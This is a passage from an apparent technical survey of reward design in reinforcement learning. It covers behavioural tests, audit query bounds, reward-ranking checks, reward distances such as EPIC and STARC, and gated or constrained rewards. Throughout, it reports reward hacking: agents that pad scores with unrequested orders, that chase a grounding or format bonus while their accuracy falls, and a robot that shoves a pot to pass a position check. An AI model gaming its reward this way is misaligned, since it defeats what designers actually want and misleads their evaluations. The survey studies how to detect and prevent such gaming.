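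Comparison seems to help detectors as well as designers. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave language models coding trajectories one at a time or in groups. The best model's detection score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 45% to 63% when it could compare several trajectories. Detectors were also better at naming the type of cheating when more of the trajectories in a group were free of cheating.

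Scripted agents can test a detector too, because the designer knows exactly what they did. Kezendirane scripted agents that padded their scores with orders nobody had requested, a trick that no prompt mentioned. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually described the extra work correctly, but it flagged none of the first five episodes or of 25 new ones. Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 25 new episodes and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described actions that had not happened.

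### The argument over behavioural tests

Cherep and colleagues argue that tests like these should be a standard part of evaluating agents. Many engineers already watch a few recordings after training, but a small sample is unreliable, and people tend to see what they expect. A systematic test should satisfy a definite condition. Let φ be the property that matters and B the result of the test. Then for any two policies,

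if φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), then B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B),

even when their scores are equal.

None of the methods above meets this demanding standard for every property. The standard is also incomplete. A full recording of everything an agent does would meet it for any property visible in behaviour, but someone would still have to work out which differences matter.

Cherep and colleagues argue that even a good reward does not make such tests unnecessary, because it does not show how an agent will act elsewhere. The CoinRun agents support this argument, since they learned to run to the right under a correct reward. A designer may also not know whether the reward is good, and a behavioural test is one way to find out.

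A designer could instead score several objectives separately, such as speed, safety and comfort. This distinguishes many policies that tie on a single total, but two policies can match on every objective and still differ in strategy. In the earlier environment with 150 independent directions of behaviour, five separate rewards would still leave at least 145 directions in which behaviour can change without affecting any score. Cherep and colleagues add that a designer can only write an objective for a property after identifying it. This limitation, which also applies to tests for a named property, is a good reason to run open-ended comparisons first.

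Cherep and colleagues describe two customer-service agents with equal satisfaction ratings, one that works through each problem and another that immediately offers a refund. Even a manager who cares only about results should want to know which is which, because easy refunds may encourage false complaints later. People who hold that only outcomes matter could safely ignore such differences if conditions never changed and the score covered every result that mattered. Cherep and colleagues accept that ordinary performance tests work well when the score identifies the property of interest.

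### How many queries an audit can need

Failing to find a harmful tie is weaker evidence than finding one. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove that in some environments an auditor needs a very large number of queries to find out how an agent behaves.

They first measure how many different behaviours are compatible with a high return. Take all the policies that the auditor considers possible and whose return is within ε of the best. Scale their occupancy measures so that each adds up to 1, and compare them with the same distance as for the bins. Then

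capacity = log₂ N

where N is the smallest number of groups that covers them all, with every member of a group within 1/H of its centre. H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. A capacity of 10 means about a thousand distinguishable behaviours.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are M possible policies, all nearly optimal and equally likely, and every pair is more than 2/H apart.
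- In any one state, at most b of them differ from a common default response.
- The auditor learns about the agent by naming a state and receiving the exact probability of each action there.

After n queries, the auditor's chance of identifying the policy is at most

(nb + 1) / M

The proof uses the fact that each query can single out at most b policies. If all n queries return the default answer, at least M − nb policies remain, and the auditor can only guess among them.

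In the paper's example, an agent enters one of M corridors at random. Each possible policy takes an unusual action in its own corridor and the default action in all the others. Every step earns a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, so all the policies earn the same reward. With 1,024 corridors, the capacity is 10 and the auditor needs 921 queries for a 90% chance of success. Each extra unit of capacity doubles the number of corridors, so the number of queries grows roughly exponentially with capacity. An auditor who only watched ordinary episodes would need about 2,360 of them for a 90% chance of seeing the unusual action. A description based on visited states would never reveal this action, because it doesn't change where the agent goes.

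High capacity alone does not make an audit hard. An eight-by-eight grid has 3,432 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one, so the capacity could be nearly 12. An auditor can still identify the agent's route with 14 queries by asking for each move in turn. The second assumption fails here because half of the possible routes begin with each of the two first moves, so the first answer rules out half of them.

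The auditor needs many more queries if each one returns a single sampled action instead of exact probabilities, because detecting a small difference requires repeated queries. The number of samples grows at least in proportion to M/d², where M is the number of corridors and d is the difference in the action's probability. For 1,024 corridors and a difference of 0.08, M/d² is 160,000.

If the auditor has a list of the possible behaviours and a set of states that distinguishes them, the audit needs only one query per state in the set. In the corridor example, that set still has about one state per corridor, so the list saves almost no queries. If the auditor could ask whether the unusual action occurs anywhere in a chosen half of the corridors, they could find it among 1,024 corridors with ten questions. The theorem does not cover such questions, or auditors who can inspect the agent's internal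 workings.

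## Checking a reward function against an intended ranking

Auditing an agent can take many queries and has to wait until the agent is trained. Testing the reward function itself takes less work and can be done before training. In the simplest test, the designer describes a few trajectories, ranks them by hand and calculates whether their returns come out in the same order. In the vase room, comparing the returns of the two routes is enough to reveal the tie.

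### Crashing, parking and arriving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this test to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the returns of two trajectories, one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one where it stays parked.

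Almost anyone would rather leave the car parked than crash it, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. For example, if a car earns 1 for every ten metres driven and loses 100 for a crash, crashing halfway through a 10 km trip earns 500 − 100 = 400, while staying parked earns 0.

Knox and colleagues then added a third trajectory, a successful trip, to find out how much risk each reward function tolerates. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with all the others ending in the halfway crash. Driving and parking have equal returns when

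G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip earns 10, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Driving and parking then have equal expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 5/6, so driving has the higher expected reward as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway through on average, the threshold is five full trips and one half trip per crash, or one crash every 55 km.

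Even the strictest of the nine reward functions ranked driving above staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, based on a rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

A realistic crash penalty would have to be very large. To demand 100,000 km between crashes in the example above, the designer would need to set the return for a crash at about −100,000. One objection is that an agent facing such a penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

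They also asked researchers how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that answered had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained agent behaved well. This can catch obvious failures, but it may also tailor the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. Comparing returns by hand avoids that problem, and it is also useful after training. If an agent does something unwanted, the designer can edit the trajectory just enough to remove that behaviour and compare the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward encourages the behaviour. If the returns are equal, the reward neither encourages nor discourages it.

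### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

With more than a few trajectories, it helps to summarise the comparison in a number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. It is a version of Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings one pair at a time:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

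P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Pairs tied in both are not counted. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The paper's example uses the same driving returns, 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash, and adds a gamble in which the car succeeds nine times in ten and crashes otherwise. A sensible person would probably rank success first, then parking, the gamble and the crash. The gamble's expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above parking. The four items form six pairs, and the table shows how the coefficient changes with the return for a crash.

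| Return for a crash | Return of the gamble | Same order | Opposite order | Tied by the reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5/√30 = 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Constant reward | Same as the rest | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0/0, undefined |

The score penalizes a tie less than a reversal, which seems reasonable for an overall measure. The constant reward needs special treatment because it contains no information, and a score of 0 would make it look the same as a reward that gets three pairs right and three wrong.

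The perfect score in the third row covers only the four items on the list. With a crash at −100, a car that crashes on 5% of its trips has an expected return of 4.5, so the reward still ranks it above parking. If the person would refuse that risk too, the disagreement lowers the coefficient only after someone adds this second gamble to the list.

Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient in tasks without a final step, as long as both trajectories in each pair begin in the same state or with the same mix of starting states. If the starting states differ, shaping can reverse the ranking of a pair.

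People can rank only so many trajectories, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how many are enough. They used a small version of Singh and colleagues' grid with the hungry and thirsty animal, and scored 54 reward functions against 1,200 trajectories. When they repeated the scoring with smaller samples, the rank correlation with the full-set scores averaged 0.83 for 12 trajectories and 0.98 for 100. Twelve may be too few in a more complicated environment. The sample also has to be varied, so they took trajectories from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores.

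### Does the coefficient help designers?

In the same paper, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry animal. When they saw only the two functions and a ranking of 12 trajectories, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each function's coefficient, and to 95% with an added chart of the rankings. They also found the task less demanding with this extra information.

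This is a fairly easy test of the coefficient. The ranking was based on the number of steps without hunger, the same measure used to judge the trained agents, so it contained no human error. The choices were also clear-cut. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on the worse one averaged fewer than two of 200 steps without hunger, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one.

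In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task. They adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, guided by an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Everyone could see the returns for each pair, but only six participants saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the other five.

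The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The 20% has a standard error of 20 points, as it would if one participant had succeeded completely and the other four had failed. Participants with the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. The study also assumed that the eight features were sufficient for the task, so it didn't test whether the coefficient helps when a needed feature is missing.

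### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the designer already has a trusted reward, a program can compare a new reward with it directly, without ranking trajectories or training an agent. Simply subtracting one reward from the other is unreliable because scaling and shaping can change every number in a reward without changing which policy is best. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which is computed in three steps.

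**1. Remove shaping.** For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the program calculates an adjusted reward:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states drawn at random, and A is a random action. The adjustment compares the reward for this move with the average reward for leaving s, the average for leaving s′ and the overall average. To see why this works, suppose someone has added shaping with potential Φ, whose average over the random states is m. The right-hand column of the next table shows what the shaping contributes to each term.

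| Term | Contribution of the shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′) | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γR(S, A, S′) | γm − γ²m |

The contributions add up to 0, so a reward and its shaped version have the same adjusted form.

The program then samples many moves and calculates the ordinary correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every reward does not change ρ.

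**3. Convert to a distance.**

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards agree perfectly up to scale, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that training would not reveal. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. When the agent always moves as intended, both rewards lead to the same best route, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards makes a safer route further from the edge worth taking.

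They also tested whether the distance predicts how well agents perform. In a simulated maze, agents trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.19. Agents trained on two learned rewards, at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one, averaged −5.47 and −5.57. Agents trained on two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, did much worse, averaging −27.3 and −30.7.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

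Suppose a designer cares about reward A but trains on reward B. The regret is the return under A that the designer loses by using the best policy for B instead of the best policy for A. Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R_A‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖ measures the overall size of the rewards. K measures how well the sampled moves cover what the two best policies do. If one of these policies chooses a move with probability 0.5 at some step, and that move is 5% of the sampled moves, K must be at least 10. If the sampling can never produce the move, no K is large enough, so the guarantee does not hold.

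In practice, the guarantee is often weak. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ‖R_A‖ is 1, γ is 0.99 and K is 10. A distance of 0.01 then guarantees a regret of at most 160, but regret cannot exceed 100 anyway, because every policy's return lies between 0 and 100. The guarantee is informative only if the distance is below about 0.006.

A large distance between two reward functions does not guarantee high regret. If the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next and the rewards depend only on the states, all policies earn the same return, so the regret is 0 however far apart the reward functions are.

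### Using what can happen in the environment

EPIC's first step averages over moves between random pairs of states, including impossible ones, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward can give almost any number for such a move, because nothing like it appeared in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to predict which states can follow s and s′, and averages over those. One of DARD's averages may still include impossible moves, but they stay close to the move being evaluated.

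DARD predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC did for learned rewards in two simulated tasks, navigation among other agents and control of a robot arm. However, Wulfe and colleagues have to assume that the environment will work in much the same way after training, an assumption that EPIC does not require.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further and constructed a family of distances that are 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. To achieve this, they remove redistribution of reward between possible next states as well as shaping. One version uses the value V(s), the expected return from state s onwards under some fixed policy, such as acting at random:

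C(s, a) = average over next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

The program then divides each adjusted reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are. The designer can choose how to measure size and distance.

STARC's guarantee covers any two policies, not just the best ones. Let d be the distance between the true reward and another reward, and let the range be the gap between the highest and lowest true returns of any policies. If the other reward ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, then

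true return of A − true return of B ≤ U × range × d

where U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. This has a useful consequence for ties. If A and B tie under the other reward, the inequality holds in both directions, so their true returns can differ by at most U × range × d. A tie that hides a large difference therefore forces the distance up, although not by much if U is large.

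The worst-case loss also has a lower bound. For some pair of policies that the other reward ranks this way, the loss is at least L × range × d, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC lacks this property, and Skalse and colleagues show that its distance can be positive even for two rewards that rank all policies the same way in every environment. DARD can fail similarly because impossible moves still influence it.

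To compare the distances in practice, they generated small random environments and 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC above. Changing the measures of size and distance raised STARC's correlation to 0.873 in one case and lowered EPIC's to 0.052 in another.

Estimating STARC from samples can add a lot of error. In a simulated task where an arm reaches for a target, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. This was still smaller than the estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward, which was 1.71, so the two were in the right order. But a designer could not use an estimate like this to show that a reward has no harmful ties.

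### Comparing rewards from sparse data

A designer who has only recorded data may know the rewards for a small share of possible moves. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 states and at least 10,000 conceivable moves between them, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that EPIC becomes unreliable in such cases. EPIC computes its averages by dividing by the number of moves that should be in the data, so missing moves distort the averages and EPIC fails to remove all of the shaping.

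One demonstration used eight states and 1,000 randomly shaped versions of one reward. When the data included every move, EPIC gave all the versions the same adjusted reward. The adjusted rewards had a standard deviation of 2.84 when a third of the moves were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

Their alternative, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), averages over the next states that appear in the data. This leaves some shaping behind, so the formula has four extra terms to cancel it:

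C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ stands for states that follow s′, and S₂ for those that follow s. S₃ covers all the starting states in the data and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. The last two steps are the same as in EPIC.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a limit on how much shaping, relative to the size of the rewards, can remain when moves are missing from the data. SRRD's limit is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes that the data include nearly all the moves that follow the environment's normal course. They also prove an upper bound on regret that shrinks to 0 as the distance between the full reward functions does.

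SRRD can also help to identify agents. Nyanhongo and colleagues collected reward functions for several agents, some inferred from the agents' behaviour and others specified by hand. They then used a program to classify new reward functions by agent, based on the most similar ones it had already been given. They ran this test in seven settings, including the strategy game StarCraft II and a set of hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each.

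| Distance | Average accuracy over the 28 cases |
|---|---|
| Correlation without removing shaping | 67.3% |
| EPIC | 69.9% |
| DARD | 70.0% |
| SRRD | 73.6% |

SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. But the average gain is modest, and part of it comes from cases where the researchers had deliberately added potential-based shaping. They left STARC out because calculating its values takes much more computation.

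### Ranking trajectories or measuring distances

The coefficient needs only a person's preferences, while the distances need a reward that the designer already trusts. A designer who had such a reward could usually train on it, so the distances are most useful on benchmarks with a known reward or when the trusted reward takes a lot of time or computing power to calculate. Gleave and colleagues accept that a true reward is rarely available in other settings. They suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other, reasoning that a large group of similar ones is more likely to be right.

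However, the coefficient ignores the size of the gaps between returns. If the walking, standing and random robots have returns of 1,020, 1,000 and 20, and a person ranks them in that order, the coefficient is 1 despite the near-tie between walking and standing. Comparing the reward with a trusted one that gives more weight to walking could reveal this near-tie. A gamble between behaviours can reveal it too. A robot that walks in 95% of episodes and behaves like the random one in the rest has an expected return of 970, which is less than the standing robot's 1,000. If the designer prefers this unreliable walker to the standing robot, adding it to the list lowers the coefficient to 0.67.

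### A high score with a tie on the pair that matters

Both kinds of score can be excellent even though the reward fails on the one comparison that the designer cares about. Suppose Alice ranks 12 trajectories in the vase room. The careful route comes first and the vase-breaking route second. In the other ten, the robot gives up after 4, 5, 6 and so on up to 13 steps, and Alice prefers it to give up sooner. The designer's reward agrees with her on 65 of the 66 pairs and ties the top two. The coefficient is

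65 / √(66 × 65) = 0.992

A reward that protects the vase but reverses the order of the two worst failures has a coefficient of (65 − 1)/66 = 0.970. This harmless reward has the lower score because the coefficient weights every pair equally, whereas training depends mostly on which behaviour ranks highest.

Adding trajectories makes the tie even harder to see. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used 500 trajectories to grade learned rewards. These form 124,750 pairs, so a single tie lowers a perfect score by about four millionths.

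Distances have a similar weakness when the important moves are rare. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward almost everywhere in their maze, but gives more reward near a decoy than at the real goal. With moves sampled from a random agent, its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017. With moves from an expert, it was practically 0, because the expert never went near the decoy. Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, about as bad as agents trained on the worst learned reward. Mixing moves from both agents raised the distance to 0.397, because the mixture reached parts of the maze that neither agent often visited alone.

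A designer can guard against this by listing the pairs that matter most and setting a minimum return gap for each. If Alice requires a gap of 5 between the careful route and the vase-breaking one, the designer's reward fails, however it ranks the other 65 pairs. Showing people which pairs are ranked differently also seems to help them more than the overall score alone. In the 2025 user study, 73% of participants liked the version with the chart best, and one explained that it showed exactly which trajectories the reward had ranked differently from the expert.

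## Breaking ties with added terms, gates and constraints

A designer who knows which behaviours tie and how they differ can add a term to the reward that reflects the difference. In the vase room, this term would be a penalty for breaking the vase. The form of the term matters, because a bonus that breaks one tie can also give the agent an easier way to earn reward than completing the task.

### Adding a term for each wanted behaviour

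Verma tried this with the question-answering agent that was equally accurate whether it searched or relied on memory. The revised reward had five parts:

reward = F1 + w_g × grounding − w_c × cost − w_r × repetition − w_a × invalid actions

F1 measures how well the answer matches the reference, as before. Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the text the agent retrieved. The other terms penalise tool calls, similar queries and malformed commands.

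With a grounding weight of 0.3, and ignoring the penalties, a right answer based on a search earns 1.3 and the same answer from memory earns 1.0, so the two no longer tie. But a wrong answer copied from a retrieved page also earns 0.3. A version of the agent that averages 0.27 for F1 and 0.50 for grounding earns 0.42. One that averages 0.20 and 0.88 earns 0.46, so training favours the version that gives worse answers.

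Something similar happened in Verma's experiment. After 500 updates, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions correctly. After 1,000, its reward had climbed to about 0.50 and its grounding score to about 88%, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. It made only about one query per question, which kept the penalties low, although some questions needed two or three. Training collapsed at update 1,302 as the responses outgrew the length limit, and it collapsed again after Verma doubled the limit.

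In the example above, any grounding weight below about 0.18 puts the more accurate agent first. Verma therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the fault lies in adding the terms together and that changing the weights would only move the problem. Still, a designer rarely knows in advance how much grounding an agent can gain for each point of accuracy it gives up.

The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain. Two later evaluations of Verma's best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. Going back to F1 alone was not a solution, because an agent trained that way made many pointless searches. Verma stopped that run after about 600 updates.

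### Paying bonuses only for right answers

A gate multiplies the extra terms by a measure of success, so that the agent can't collect them without a right answer. Verma's version is

reward = F1 + g(F1) × (grounding bonus − penalties), where g(F1) = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

The gate g is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Because g rises gradually, an almost correct answer still gets a little reward for good grounding. The table compares the two rewards, again with a grounding weight of 0.3 and no penalties.

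| Attempt | Plain sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, based on a search | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Right answer, from memory | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer, copied from a search result | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, from memory | 0 | 0 |

The gate still distinguishes between right answers and removes the reward for a well-grounded wrong one. But it also makes all completely wrong answers tie and switches off their penalties, so an agent that makes 50 useless searches before answering wrongly loses nothing for the searches. Verma warns that on very hard tasks, where almost every answer is wrong, the gate blocks nearly all the extra guidance. For such tasks, Verma suggests first training the agent on worked examples or giving more partial credit.

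Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. In a later comparison, an agent trained without the gate did worse but did not collapse, so something besides the gate may also have helped prevent the earlier failure.

In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison while training an agent to answer difficult medical questions by searching the web. They wanted correct answers in a required format. When they added a bonus for correct formatting, whether or not the answer was right, the format score rose steadily during training, but correctness fluctuated without a clear trend. The agent had learned to force out an answer before it ran out of space, even a wrong one, because any well-formatted answer earned some reward.

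The revised reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0 for any wrong answer. With this reward, correctness rose steadily and the format score improved too.

The format bonus did harm even though it was a small part of the total reward, probably because Lin and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of each group. When every attempt in a group is wrong, this division magnifies a small bonus, as in the earlier example of tidy formatting. The gated reward gives every wrong answer 0, so a group of wrong answers has no effect.

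The agent's score on a benchmark of 140 medical questions rose from 52.2% to 55.7% after training with the gate, or about five more correct answers. This result compares the agent before and after training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gate.

### Tie-breakers that keep failures below successes

A gate gives up on distinguishing failures. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, distinguish them with a small bonus that can never lift a failure above a success:

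reward = success + λ × quality

Success is 0 or 1, quality lies between 0 and 1, and λ is positive but less than 1. If λ is 0.2, failures earn between 0 and 0.2, and successes earn between 1 and 1.2.

Suppose a robot succeeds in all four attempts in a group, but the attempts have different quality scores. Deng and colleagues calculate a leave-one-out advantage for each attempt by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts from its reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

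| Quality | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.18 | 1.073 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.127 | −0.107 |

With a reward for success alone, all four advantages would be 0. If the last attempt had failed with the same quality, its advantage would be −1.107, so failing matters about ten times as much as being clumsy. Dividing by the standard deviation would lose this proportion, because the advantages in the table would become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 however small λ is.

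Deng and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with five training runs per setting. They measured quality by the strongest force the robot applied to any object other than its target. The method needed 22% to 56% fewer attempts than ordinary GRPO to reach the same success rate. Much of the reduction came from groups of attempts that ordinary GRPO would have discarded because they all had the same outcome.

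In one task, a tie in the reward allowed a harmful shortcut. The robot had to lift a can and place it beside a pot, but the program checked only the objects' final positions, so shoving the pot towards the can earned the same reward. Across the five runs, the rate of shoving was 0.7% to 7.0% with ordinary GRPO and 0.6% to 1.3% with the quality bonus. It reached 20% with RL-ZVP, which breaks ties using the policy's own uncertainty. The quality score had no rule about pots, but it penalised the shove because it penalised hard contact in general. A designer may therefore not need to foresee every shortcut.

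Each method had 25 trials on a real robot. The robot trained with the quality bonus placed the can properly six times and never shoved the pot. With ordinary GRPO, it placed the can properly four times and shoved the pot once. With RL-ZVP, it placed the can properly twice and shoved the pot five times. These counts are too small to separate the quality bonus from ordinary GRPO, though the quality bonus may reduce shoving compared with RL-ZVP.

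Deng and colleagues also varied λ and replaced the quality score with random numbers. The table shows how many fewer attempts each version needed to match ordinary GRPO's best score, after a deduction for unwanted contacts.

| λ | Lift a pot, real quality | Move a can, real quality | Lift a pot, random numbers | Move a can, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 41% | Never matched it | 24% |
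| 0.5 | 49% | 48% | Never matched it | 33% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 41% | Never matched it | Never matched it |
| 1 | 25% | 3% | Never matched it | Never matched it |
| 2 | 53% | Never matched it | Never matched it | Never matched it |

The method works over a wide range of λ below 1 and becomes erratic above 1, where a failure can outrank a success. The results with random numbers show that the added term has to measure something useful as well as break ties.

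However, a bonus can lower the success rate even when every success earns more than every failure. Suppose one robot succeeds 90% of the time with an average quality of 0.2, and another succeeds 80% of the time with an average quality of 0.9. If λ is 0.2, their expected rewards are 0.94 and 0.98, so training favours the robot that fails twice as often. A bonus with weight λ can lower the success rate by up to λ, so a designer who would accept a loss of at most two percentage points should set λ no higher than 0.02.

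Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that policy changes that improve quality do not, on the whole, reduce success. They acknowledge that this is difficult to verify in a full-sized model. The assumption seems reasonable when collisions cause failures, but it is less reliable for a robot that rarely succeeds, because standing still avoids every collision.

### Penalties and credits for single steps

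A bonus for the whole attempt doesn't identify which action was at fault. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) use a program to check each action against fixed rules, such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused, and penalise any action that breaks a rule. The agent still gets its usual reward for completing the task. Li and Shi argue that programs can detect a bad action much more reliably than they can measure progress.

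One test of added penalties used TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and penalised destructive commands such as deleting a database. Over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, agents trained only on the outcome broke the rules 3.71 times per episode, compared with 0.66 for agents that also received penalties. Their success rates were 12.2% and 9.7% respectively, a difference within the variation between runs. The penalised agents had not simply become passive, since they took about 13 productive actions per episode, against about four for the others.

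This is good evidence that the penalty reduced harm. It is weaker evidence that the penalty doesn't lower task success, because both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, and the penalty might lower a capable agent's success rate more.

When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept the penalties, the success rate fell to zero in every run. They call this the inaction trap, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. They recommend penalising specific actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid a penalty for lack of progress by not trying. They also recommend giving credit for the correct alternative, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an account, and showing the agent a few examples of it early in training. Without the credit and the examples, the agents did not reliably learn to complete tasks and follow the rules.

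Partial credit can also help when every attempt fails, but only if some attempts earn more of it than others. In theorem proving, Li and Shi gave credit each time the agent reduced the number of goals left to prove. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached a 90% success rate after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 with the outcome reward alone. In software repair, they tried giving credit for each hidden test passed, but no attempt passed any, so the credit was always zero.

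Credits bring back the danger that an agent will collect them repeatedly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, address this with two kinds of step reward. Before training, a language model writes a list of conditions for each type of task, covering useful information, completed subgoals and invalid actions. One reward checks every step against the list. The other, called the breakthrough reward, pays for each useful condition only the first time the agent meets it. The two are combined as

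step reward = 0.2 × (reward for every match) + 0.8 × (reward for first matches)

Suppose four useful conditions are worth 0.25 each, and one of them is opening the fridge. If the agent were rewarded for every match, opening the fridge ten times would earn 2.5, more than the 1.0 for meeting all four conditions once. Under the combined reward, the ten openings earn 0.7 and the four conditions still earn 1.0. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since 20 openings would earn 1.2. Rewarding only first matches would remove it, but in the household game ALFWorld, that lowered the success rate from 92.0% to 88.3%.

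The method helped small models that rarely succeeded at first. In early training, 96.5% of one model's attempts failed, and 85.6% of its groups of attempts contained no success. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters won 92.0% of household games, compared with 77.9% for ordinary GRPO. On an online shopping task, the figures were 78.4% and 71.4%. The best competing method, which also assigns credit to individual steps, reached 91.7% in the household games and 75.5% in the shopping task, so the method's advantage in the games is negligible. These tests measure whether agents succeed, not whether the step rewards also changed how the successful agents behaved.

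### Limiting the unwanted behaviour

Penalties set a price on unwanted behaviour, and an agent will pay it if the behaviour earns enough. A constraint sets a limit instead:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected amount of the unwanted behaviour, and d is the most the designer will accept.

In the vase room, the designer's reward was 6 for breaking the vase and 5 for a careful route with one extra step. Suppose Alice can accept a broken vase in at most 10% of episodes. The best policy always breaks the vase if the penalty for doing so is below 1, and never breaks it if the penalty is above 1. At exactly 1, both routes earn 5, and so does every random mixture of them, so no fixed penalty can single out the policy that breaks the vase in 10% of episodes. The constraint does, because that policy has the highest return within the limit, 0.9 × 5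 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.1. For this reason, many algorithms for constrained problems adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise.

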